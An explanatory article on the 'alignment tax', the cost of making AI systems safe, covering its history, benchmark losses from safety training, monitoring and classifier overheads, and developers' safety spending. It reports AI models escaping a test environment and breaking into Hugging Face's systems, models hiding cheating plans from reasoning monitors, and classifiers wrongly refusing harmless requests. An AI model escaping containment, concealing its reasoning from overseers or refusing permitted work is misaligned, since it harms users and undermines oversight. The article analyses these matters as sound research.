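# The alignment tax: what AI safety costs, which developers pay it, and how unequal spending affects the race

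## What the alignment tax is

The alignment tax is the extra cost of a safe AI system compared with an equally useful one built without safety work. Researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. Getting a system to do that reliably takes work that a less careful developer could skip, and the finished product may be slower, more expensive to run or more likely to refuse requests. In their entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, markovial and Dakara warn that the word "tax" can mislead, since the literature uses it for developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as for money. Some authors write "safety tax" instead.

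The costs arise at different stages of a model's life. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then fits the model to its purpose, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. Inference is the use of the finished model, and every answer to a customer uses some computing power. Safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and developers usually run them before release.

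Safety work can add costs at any stage of developing and running a model. A developer may filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model further to refuse harmful requests, run a second program that checks each answer, or delay release until evaluators finish. Developers seldom build a version without these measures for comparison, so the size of the tax is usually an estimate.

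### The two limiting cases

markovial and Dakara mark out the range with two extremes. Under "No Tax", the aligned system costs nothing extra and works just as well, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", alignment is impossible in practice: AISafety.info's *What is an alignment tax*, an introductory article, describes an aligned system that would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power or be completely useless. Society would then have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI. Both entries place the real figure somewhere in between, which is a safe guess but not a very informative one.

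A zero tax would remove the motive for cutting corners, but a developer might still deploy an unaligned system by mistake because it could not tell aligned and unaligned systems apart. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) questions the assumption that "No Tax" is the best case, since the work that makes a system safer might also make it better at its job. A developer would then do that work for purely commercial reasons.

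### Where the idea came from

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to "Current work in AI alignment", a talk the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer.

Yudkowsky's version, published in 2017 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, covered only time. He compared two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He thought the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less.

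His reasons came mostly from ordinary engineering. Careful teams build extra monitoring components, review every change, test for longer and turn down quick fixes they cannot inspect. NASA, by his account, wrote some nearly bug-free software at a hundred times the cost per line. These analogies are loose, and he offered them as his impression of what is normal rather than as measurements. They do support the point that alignment could be simple in theory and still add a great deal of time in practice, as most demanding features do in new software.

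Christiano widened the idea to cover any sacrifice, not just time. In the talk he said there may be a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and he called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". That October he posted the talk's overview slide in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The slide separates making AI aligned from making it competent and from coping with its effects on the world. The researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment on the post that the tax there applies only to alignment. It excludes money that a developer spends on making its system more capable.

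Christiano also distinguished paying the tax from reducing it. To pay it, companies or governments must be willing to bear the extra cost and wait to use a system until it is aligned. Developers might be persuaded individually to do this, or they might all agree to pay. Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. They only have to bring it below a developer's willingness to pay, which is the largest tax the developer will accept before it cuts or drops safety work. Reducing the tax can work even with developers who care little about safety, but the research might not succeed.

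Machine-learning researchers now often use the term more narrowly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a drop in test scores:

Δ = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

Here Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests, taken before and after safety training. A model that scored 70 before and 67 after would have an alignment tax of three points. This is easy to measure because both versions of the model exist, but the formula leaves out most of what Yudkowsky had in mind. For example, Sun and colleagues propose a remedy in which the training program periodically computes which changes to the model would damage its general abilities. Δ does not include the additional computing power this takes.

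### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike gives a fuller breakdown in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post circulating by January 2023, when he worked on safety at OpenAI.

The performance tax is the loss of ability in the finished system. If the unaligned model performs at level Z on some task and the aligned model performs worse, the gap is the tax on that task. Test scores can show this gap, but Leike prefers to express it as the extra inference compute the aligned model needs to reach Z. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, he gives the tax as 40%, which looks like a mistake. The four answers include the one the model would have produced anyway, so total compute rises from 1 to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, a tax of 30%.

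This tax can be negative. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to similarly sized models that had only been pre-trained, which are hard to steer. He adds that the comparison ignores content restrictions, which may raise the tax when a model refuses a legitimate request.

The development tax covers researchers' time, software, computing power and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. Leike estimates that most of it does not depend on the size of the model, so it should become a smaller share of the total cost as models grow, although he also expects developers to put larger teams on more expensive models.

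The last type is the time-to-deployment tax, the calendar time it takes to turn a pre-trained model into one aligned well enough to release. Leike credits the researcher Richard Ngo with framing this type of tax. Staff collect example requests and good answers, train the model on them, gather comparisons between its outputs, train a second model to predict those preferences, run reinforcement learning against that second model and have people evaluate the result. Because these steps run in sequence, more money does not easily shorten the process, but practice does. Leike describes a fall from about nine months to three as OpenAI reused its tools and data. He did not expect the saving to last, because more capable models will do work that people struggle to judge, and existing methods will then no longer be enough.

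An alignment tax hurts a developer in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive there.

Leike makes an exception for AI systems that a laboratory uses internally for alignment research, because they have no customers to lose. Suppose an unaligned system could do the research for each new model for 1% of that model's development budget. A tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to 11%, which a laboratory could plausibly afford. If humanity needs to find only one lasting solution to alignment, even a tenfold or hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable, as long as people could raise enough money in time. Delay would still be a problem, because if alignment research falls behind the growth of AI capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike regards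 as a very difficult coordination problem.

The argument seems broadly right, but it depends on the research starting at 1% of the budget. If it had started at 10%, the same tax would take it to 110%. Leike himself notes that the costs would compound if the tax rose with each generation of models. A laboratory also has a limited number of chips. If a research system needs ten times the computing power for each result and the laboratory cannot get ten times the chips, the performance tax delays the results, which is what Leike wanted to avoid.

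### Costs that end and costs that recur

The size of the tax also depends on how often a developer has to do the safety work. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts "once-and-done" problems with ongoing ones. Error-correcting codes dealt with noise on communication lines, and engineers have applied them with little effort ever since. Computer security is an ongoing problem because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture, requiring a large effort at the start and a smaller one for as long as the technology is in use.

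Researching a new safety method and writing the software for it are mostly one-off costs for an AI developer, because later models can reuse both. But a program that checks every answer adds to the cost of each one, so the total grows with the number of customers. A safety measure that is cheap to develop can therefore be expensive to run, and vice versa.

However, a recurring cost need not fall on every use. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the same forum, proposes reserving expensive safeguards for the few actions that could end in catastrophe. If one action in a thousand costs a hundred times as much and the rest cost the same as before, the total rises by about 10%. This saving depends on recognising the dangerous actions beforehand, because any that are missed will run without the safeguards.

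### Whose cost it is

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) includes less visible costs to the developer, such as losing the advantage of being first to market and forgoing income from products it declines to build. The paper also notes that safer products can bring better sales, a better reputation and fewer lawsuits. The developer's net cost is what remains after these returns, and Askell and colleagues think some cost is likely to remain.

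The costs and benefits of safety are different for society than for a developer because of externalities, which are harms from the developer's choices that fall on others. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. A driver might pay extra for better brakes, but the pedestrians those brakes would protect have no part in the sale. Companies therefore tend to spend less on preventing such harm than its prevention is worth to society. To examine a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this.

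### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. A developer plans an AI assistant for accountants and can build it with or without safety work. Newer products will replace either version on the same date, two years after the earliest possible launch.

| | Without safety work | With safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $200 million | $220 million |
| Revenue per month | $25 million | $24.5 million |
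| Months on sale | 24 | 23 |
| Total revenue | $600 million | $563.5 million |
| Revenue minus cost to build | $400 million | $343.5 million |

The development tax is $20 million. The time-to-deployment tax is $25 million, for the lost month of sales. The performance tax is $500,000 a month for 23 months, or $11.5 million. Together they come to $56.5 million, about 14% of what the developer would otherwise have made. The delay costs the most, but only because rivals determine when sales end. If the aligned product could also stay on sale for 24 months, the total tax would fall to $32 million.

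Customers might cover the cost. The developer would break even if the aligned version earned about $27 million a month, 8% more than the other version. Without that premium, the choice depends on the expected cost of accidents. Suppose safety work cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 2%. If an accident would cost the developer $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business, the safety work saves it $80 million on average, and it should choose the aligned version on profit alone. If an accident would cost only $500 million, the average saving is $40 million. A developer that considers only profit would pay no more than that for safety work, which is $16.5 million less than the tax.

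If the risk also includes $2 billion of harm to people who never bought the product, reducing it is worth $160 million to them on average. The safety work is then clearly worthwhile for everyone taken together, but the developer in the $500 million case still turns it down. The developer would do the work if a court made it pay a little over a tenth of the outsiders' losses.

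## What safety measures cost in performance, computing power and time

Figures for the alignment tax are hard to compare because researchers report them in different units, such as test points, percentages of computing power or hours of work. Each figure also depends on what the researchers took as the version without safety work. Most measurements of the performance tax come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers.

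### Language models in 2021 and 2022

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with a very light safety measure. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put a prompt of about 4,600 words before every request. It contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers also trained some models, without human feedback, to behave as though the prompt were always there. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

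On two sets of programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models clearly worse and the two largest noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, models of every size scored slightly lower with the prompt. That drop may not mean much, because the format of the questions changed scores far more than the prompt did. Askell, Bai and colleagues warned that heavier measures might still carry a large alignment tax.

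OpenAI tested a heavier measure with InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had only pre-trained, and followed the sequence Leike describes, from example answers to reinforcement learning on human preferences. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to predict how a description continues, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax.

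To remedy this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning. Each step combined a change that would earn the model more reward with one that would make it better at predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. They used eight times as many pre-training examples as reinforcement-learning ones. The performance losses shrank on every test, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed on DROP, translation and the second version of SQuAD. Raters liked its answers about as much as before. A simpler alternative, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model, lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

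This remedy reduces the loss in performance, but the extra updates take more computing power during development. The final training run with pre-training updates used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a quadrillion calculations a second), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. That figure leaves out experimental runs and the pay of some 40 contractors, though Ouyang and colleagues put the whole cost at a fraction of GPT-3's.

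The lost points may also have mattered little to customers. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Public benchmarks tend to cover classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), found that this training improved a pre-trained model's scores on almost all the language tests used. This is weak evidence that safety training does not reduce performance, because a developer with no interest in safety would still train its model to follow instructions, which customers want. The proper comparison is with a model that had the same training for usefulness but none for safety.

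### Reasoning models

Later work comes closer to that comparison by studying reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested existing reasoning models before and after training them on 1,000 safety examples, so the models were already useful before the safety training.

The researchers tested two sets of examples. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. SafeChain, built by another team, contains long written reasoning. To measure harm, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and used an automatic judge to count the harmful answers.

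The main model tested was s1.1-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Before safety training, its average accuracy on competition mathematics, a second set of mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions was 63.4%. Accuracy fell to 56.3% with SafeChain and 32.5% with DirectRefusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8% with SafeChain and 0.8% with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal more than erased the gains from reasoning training, because the model from which s1.1-32B descends had scored 40.8% before that training. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of this tax was lost performance.

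The pattern varied across models. The table gives accuracy on GPQA (the set of science questions) and the share of harmful answers, both as percentages.

| Model | GPQA: before | GPQA: DirectRefusal | GPQA: SafeChain | Harmful: before | Harmful: DirectRefusal | Harmful: SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
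| LIMO32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Training on SafeChain's safety examples lowered LIMO32B's accuracy by eight points without making it safer. DeepSeek32B lost only one point, although its safety also improved little. A larger model in the same family as DeepSeek32B wrote SafeChain's text, and Huang and colleagues guessed that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what a model would write anyway.

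SafeChain had reported that training on its data improved some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of their main tests. They used only 1,000 of SafeChain's harmful questions, which might explain part of the difference.

A later test supported the guess about familiar text. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, and three sets of safety examples. Ordinary safety training cut the model's average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, 40.7% or 21.1%, depending on the set. When the model rewrote the examples in its own words before training, accuracy was 48.7%, 44.1% and 42.3%, and the share of safe answers on the three main safety tests stayed above 96%. Rewriting recovered much of the loss on the first and third sets but little on the second,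 leaving a tax of 9 to 16 points across the three.

This replication is not fully independent, because Tiansheng Huang is an author of both papers. Oddly, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, before any safety training, while a standard model of the same size scored 57.4%. A possible cause is the limit of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning and answer together, which may have cut off models that reason at length. If so, some of the changes in accuracy reflect changes in output length.

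*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that other remedies also reduce the loss, though a slight one remains.

Frontier developers probably lose fewer points than these experiments suggest. Both teams trained on safety examples alone, after reasoning training had finished. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose method Huang and colleagues simplified, combined its harmlessness training with further reasoning training. Mixing the two should protect a model's abilities, much as OpenAI's pre-training updates did. The large losses seem to come from applying crude safety training to a small model.

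### Monitoring

Some safety measures monitor a model's behavior rather than change the model, so they keep using compute for as long as it is in use. OpenAI's August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

The system's small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power as the concern grows. The investigators examine the model's actions, its written reasoning if available, and the whole sequence of events. If a serious breach seems likely, the system alerts staff, who must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The 20% figure does not include staff time.

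OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools, such as running code. For Astra, a stronger model that it had not yet released, the requirement covers all use with tools. Other inference falls outside the requirement, so the overhead for the company as a whole is smaller than 20%:

total overhead = 20% × share of inference covered

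Monitoring 5% of inference adds 1% to inference compute, monitoring 30% adds 6%, and monitoring all of it adds the full 20%. If inference were half of all the computing a developer did, the 6% increase would add 3% to the developer's total compute.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* missed this distinction and described OpenAI as giving a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to monitoring. Even on a cluster that did nothing except monitored inference, the share would be a sixth, because 20 units of monitoring would accompany every 100 units of other work. With 30% coverage it would be under 6%.

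The 20% is also an average over different kinds of work, and OpenAI notes that the overhead varies substantially. Suppose a developer monitors a tenth of its inference at an overhead of 50% and another fifth at 5%. The average overhead on monitored work is still 20% and the total is still 6%, but five of those six points come from a tenth of the inference. Reducing the overhead on that tenth would save far more than reducing it on the rest.

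OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the 20% computing overhead of its new safety monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). It will therefore have to buy more chips or do less with the ones it has. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead reduces the amount of monitored work by about 17%.

### Classifiers and wrongful refusals

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of a narrower safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. These programs screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They use computing power and block some harmless requests by mistake.

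Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, compared with an unguarded model. It puts the successor's overhead at about 1% and its refusal rate at 0.05%. In a service with ten million harmless requests a day, the first version would add 38,000 wrongful refusals a day, while the successor would refuse 5,000 harmless requests.

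The reduction in computing power required looks solid. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the successor, compares four designs. The first row is the team's own version of the older system, rebuilt for the comparison.

| Design | Compute overhead (older system = 100) | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% |
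| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Detector inside the model first, expensive classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first change increased the computing power the system needed. Cunningham and colleagues then made most of their savings by running the more demanding classifier less often. In the final design, a simple detector reads calculations the main model has already made, which takes almost no extra computing power, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Newer models and better software also helped. In the third design, the updated second-stage classifier, taken by itself, needed a third of the computing power its predecessor did.

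If the older system's compute overhead was 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's "roughly 1%". The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the second design, which uses more compute than the older system. Relative to the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic calculated the 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that takes less compute to run.

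The improvement in refusals is much less certain. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older system again, it refused only 0.073% of production requests, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The original 0.38-point rise may have been partly noise, since Anthropic said it was not statistically significant when it first announced the classifiers. The final design also refuses slightly more requests than the two before it, but it uses only an eighth as much computing power as the third design.

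The paper's 0.05% is the share of all requests that the system flagged in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Some of those requests may have deserved refusal, which would make the system's rate of wrongful refusals lower. However, the figure excludes requests that the main model refuses by itself, so it does not measure how often customers are refused answers to harmless questions overall.

Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% are figures for different tasks. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for one kind of forbidden content. OpenAI's investigators follow long sequences of actions and look for theft, sabotage and attempts to defeat safeguards, which takes more reading and judgement.

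### Keeping written reasoning readable

OpenAI's investigators can use a model's written reasoning only as long as people or programs can read it and it reflects how the model reached its answer. Other kinds of training can make the reasoning harder to read and a less accurate record of that process.

When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, as it often does, training will favour shorthand, mixed languages or private symbols over plain English in the intermediate steps if they lead to correct answers more quickly. A developer could also build a model that passes long lists of numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. This might be more efficient, since each word captures only a little of what the model has computed, but an overseer could not read those steps.

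Penalising a model for writing down a plan to cheat can make its written reasoning less reliable for detecting cheating. The model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing down the plan. A developer can avoid this risk by not training on the reasoning, but then gives up a direct way of correcting bad behaviour.

A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable gives up whatever capability or speed it could have gained from the methods it turns down. Leike's measure of the performance tax, extra inference compute, works here too. Suppose a model with readable reasoning needs 6,000 tokens to solve a typical problem and a model that uses private shorthand needs 4,000. If each token takes the same amount of compute, the tax is 50%. If the second model can also solve problems that the first cannot solve at any length, no amount of extra compute will close the gap on those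 problems.

The performance a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable does not appear in its accounts. To measure the loss, the developer would have to train the less readable model as well, or at least a small version of it. When someone improves a method of reasoning without words, the loss grows for every developer that has ruled the method out, even if those developers change nothing.

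If a model's reasoning were no longer readable, investigators would have to work out what it was doing from its actions and internal activity alone. They would probably need more computing power to reach the same confidence, and they might not reach it at all. A developer that still wanted the same level of safety would then lose some of its savings on reasoning to extra monitoring.

### Security upgrades and testing

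Security work mostly adds to the development and time-to-deployment taxes, and companies publish fewer figures on it. In the August post, OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The post mentions a two-week pause in some training but does not give the total delay or the amount spent.

The post does explain where the effort went. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI then stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code and went through the remaining work item by item. Engineers isolated model-written code more strictly, cut risky work off from the internet, removed vulnerable shared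 services and began continuously testing the defences with simulated attacks. Several weeks after the incident, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for a secure environment. In an earlier statement about Astra, OpenAI also listed encryption and stronger protection for the model's parameters.

Only part of this belongs to the alignment tax, because a company with valuable models would pay to keep thieves out even if it cared nothing for safety. The tax includes just the security it would otherwise have skipped, and no one can tell from OpenAI's description how much that is. The loss from waiting is equally hard to judge. A chip that cannot run one experiment can often run another, so the loss depends on how valuable the postponed work was.

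The cost of testing is better documented. Anthropic had people spend an estimated 1,736 hours, roughly one person's working year, attacking the final version of its classifiers in about 198,000 attempts. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, that would cost about $260,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. But earlier rounds had already involved about 695,000 attempts against the older system, 226,000 against the second design and 569,000 against the third (Cunningham et al.). Each redesign needed a new round because earlier results might no longer apply.

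Working hours also differ from calendar time, since twenty testers could finish 1,736 hours of work in little more than two weeks, and a developer in a hurry could hire more. The work that follows is slower, because engineers must fix each serious weakness and testers must then try again. Leike's figure of about three months to turn a pre-trained model into a releasable one includes evaluation by people, but he does not say how much of that time the evaluation took.

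### Whether the tax is falling

The classifiers are the best evidence that it is. Over two generations, Anthropic reduced the computing power one safeguard needed from nearly a quarter of what it takes to run the model to about a hundredth, while making the safeguard stronger. The methods don't seem specific to weapons. Running a light check on everything and a more intensive check on a small share should work for other kinds of monitoring, and OpenAI's system already has the same structure.

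Benchmark losses are weaker evidence of how the performance tax has changed, because the studies measured different things. The InstructGPT experiments compared an assistant with a raw pre-trained model on reading and translation, while the s1.1 experiments compared two versions of a reasoning model on mathematics and science. The losses were much larger for s1.1, but that does not mean the tax rose between 2022 and 2025. Nor does Xie and colleagues' improvement mean it has fallen for the companies at the frontier. In each line of work, researchers found a loss and then a way to reduce it.

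More capable models also needed more monitoring and stricter isolation. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the internal use of its best models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs. It then extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain level of ability, and extended it again when Astra's skill at cyberattacks came close to a danger threshold. OpenAI also applies its strictest isolation to Astra and to other work involving cyberattacks.

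The share of inference that needs monitoring can easily grow faster than monitoring becomes more efficient. For example, if a developer monitors 5% of its inference at an overhead of 20%, monitoring adds 1% to its total inference compute. If its engineers then halve the overhead to 10%, but its models become capable enough that it must monitor half of all inference, monitoring adds 5%.

The tax therefore seems to be falling for a given safeguard against a given danger. The published figures do not show whether the total cost of the safeguards a frontier model needs is rising or falling, though OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that it is rising.

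Even a perfectly measured benchmark loss would capture only part of the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on a new method of safety training, measures the tax as a drop in performance, much as Sun and colleagues do, so a model whose reasoning stays the same or improves has no tax. This is a reasonable target for someone designing a training method. But suppose a model reasons as well after safety training as before, refuses one harmless request in fifty, needs monitoring that adds 6% to its inference compute and goes on sale a month late. Under this definition, its safety tax is zero, the same as that of a rival that reasons equally well and has none of these drawbacks.

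## What competing developers spend on safety

Developers publish little about their safety spending, so outsiders estimate it from staff numbers, computing power, publications and company accounts. These measures cover different parts of the cost, and companies define "safety" differently. Safety spending also differs from the alignment tax. It includes some work that improves the product and would have happened anyway, and it leaves out the money a developer loses by delaying a launch or releasing a less capable model.

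### Staff

In March 2026 Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist had asked for the count after the companies declined to provide figures.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. It defined safety work broadly to include aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and protecting users' mental health. It also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. The count could therefore be too high or too low. Including bug hunters, who are often not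 employees, inflates the share, but Glass.ai would miss safety researchers who have no public profile.

The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic (119), which leaves 254 for the other three companies combined. Anthropic replied that 119 was materially too low because safety is part of all its key teams' work, not a separate department. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, and xAI did not respond. None of the four companies gave its own number.

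The objection has some force, because a count of full-time staff leaves out engineers who spend one day a week on safety, and 1,000 of them would do as much safety work as 200 full-time staff. But even if Glass.ai found only one in three of the safety staff, the true share would still be only about 10%. The companies could easily settle the question by publishing figures.

The share also depends on which employees are counted. The total presumably includes salespeople, lawyers and accountants, and if only half of the 11,000 did technical work, 373 people would be 6.8% of the technical staff. A small team can also still be effective. About a dozen people at Google DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

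Anthropic has since moved more people into safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company was transferring more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Mathur, 2026, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to projects in these areas, mainly from the pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams.

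The number of safety staff Anthropic started with is disputed. Another 100 would be an increase of more than 80% if it had 119, or a quarter if it had 400. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to its share prospectus as cited in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 100 people are about 2% of its workforce.

The transfers are better evidence of a cost than the Glass.ai count because at least the earlier group had been building and running models, and Anthropic gave up that work when it moved them. Some of their new work may be ordinary security, which isn't part of the alignment tax.

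### Computing power

Staff numbers also don't show how much computing power safety researchers have. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024 it had disbanded the team of about 25 people and was reassigning the remaining members within the company.

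The team never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI gave the team far less in its regular budget, which it revised every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused requests for extra chips between revisions. The team still did some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back more ambitious ideas.

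The claim looks reliable, although Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said access got worse after the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said the team had problems from the start. But they agreed on the main point, and Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

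The promise was also vague. One source said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

Even the most generous of these readings would have meant a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power, because the 20% referred to what the company had secured by July 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Leading AI companies* (2026) that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If the company's computing power grew at that rate from 100 units in 2023, it would reach 2,700 units by 2026. A team with a constant 20 units would then have 0.7% of the total, and a team with 5 units would have 0.2%.

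In September 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety work, including monitoring, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). That is 135 to 270 of 2,700 units, roughly 7 to 14 times the 20 units in the generous reading of the pledge, even though the figure sounds smaller than the pledge.

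The two percentages also cover different work. OpenAI's pledge was for research on controlling future systems, while Chen was describing safety work in general, much of which could be monitoring current models. In the earlier example, monitoring 30% of inference added 3% to a developer's total compute, which alone would be 30% to 60% of the shift.

Chen also gave only the increase in the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to safety, without stating the total. An increase of 5 to 10 percentage points would bring the share to 7% to 12% if it had been 2%, or to 15% to 20% if it had been 10%. In Newsroom America's account, Chen mentioned faster handoffs between the research and security teams, but no transfer of staff like Anthropic's.

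Safety researchers benefit from getting chips sooner as well as from getting more of them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to move many paused jobs to more secure environments, and it put safety and alignment work ahead of other jobs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Neither the 20% nor Chen's figure would include the benefit to a safety researcher of getting chips a month before everyone else.

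In a sample week in July 2026, the only week for which Anthropic has published a total, safety took 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The share was 12% for "AI-driven" research and development, which presumably means research that Anthropic's models carry out. The two percentages have different bases, so they can't be added together.

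One week is a short sample, and safety's share can change whenever a training run starts or ends. If safety used 6 of 100 units of computing and a large training run added 50 more, its share would fall to 4% without any cut in safety work. The percentage also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Even so, a share of research computing over a stated period is easier to interpret than a promise with no timetable or a shift from an unknown starting point.

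### Publications

Published research is easier for outsiders to count. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog and 86 from Anthropic's, along with 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while the Google DeepMind index starts in 2023.

Finke had Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, use each item's title to estimate the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time to the share of each company's items that were about safety. That share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised him, given Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first.

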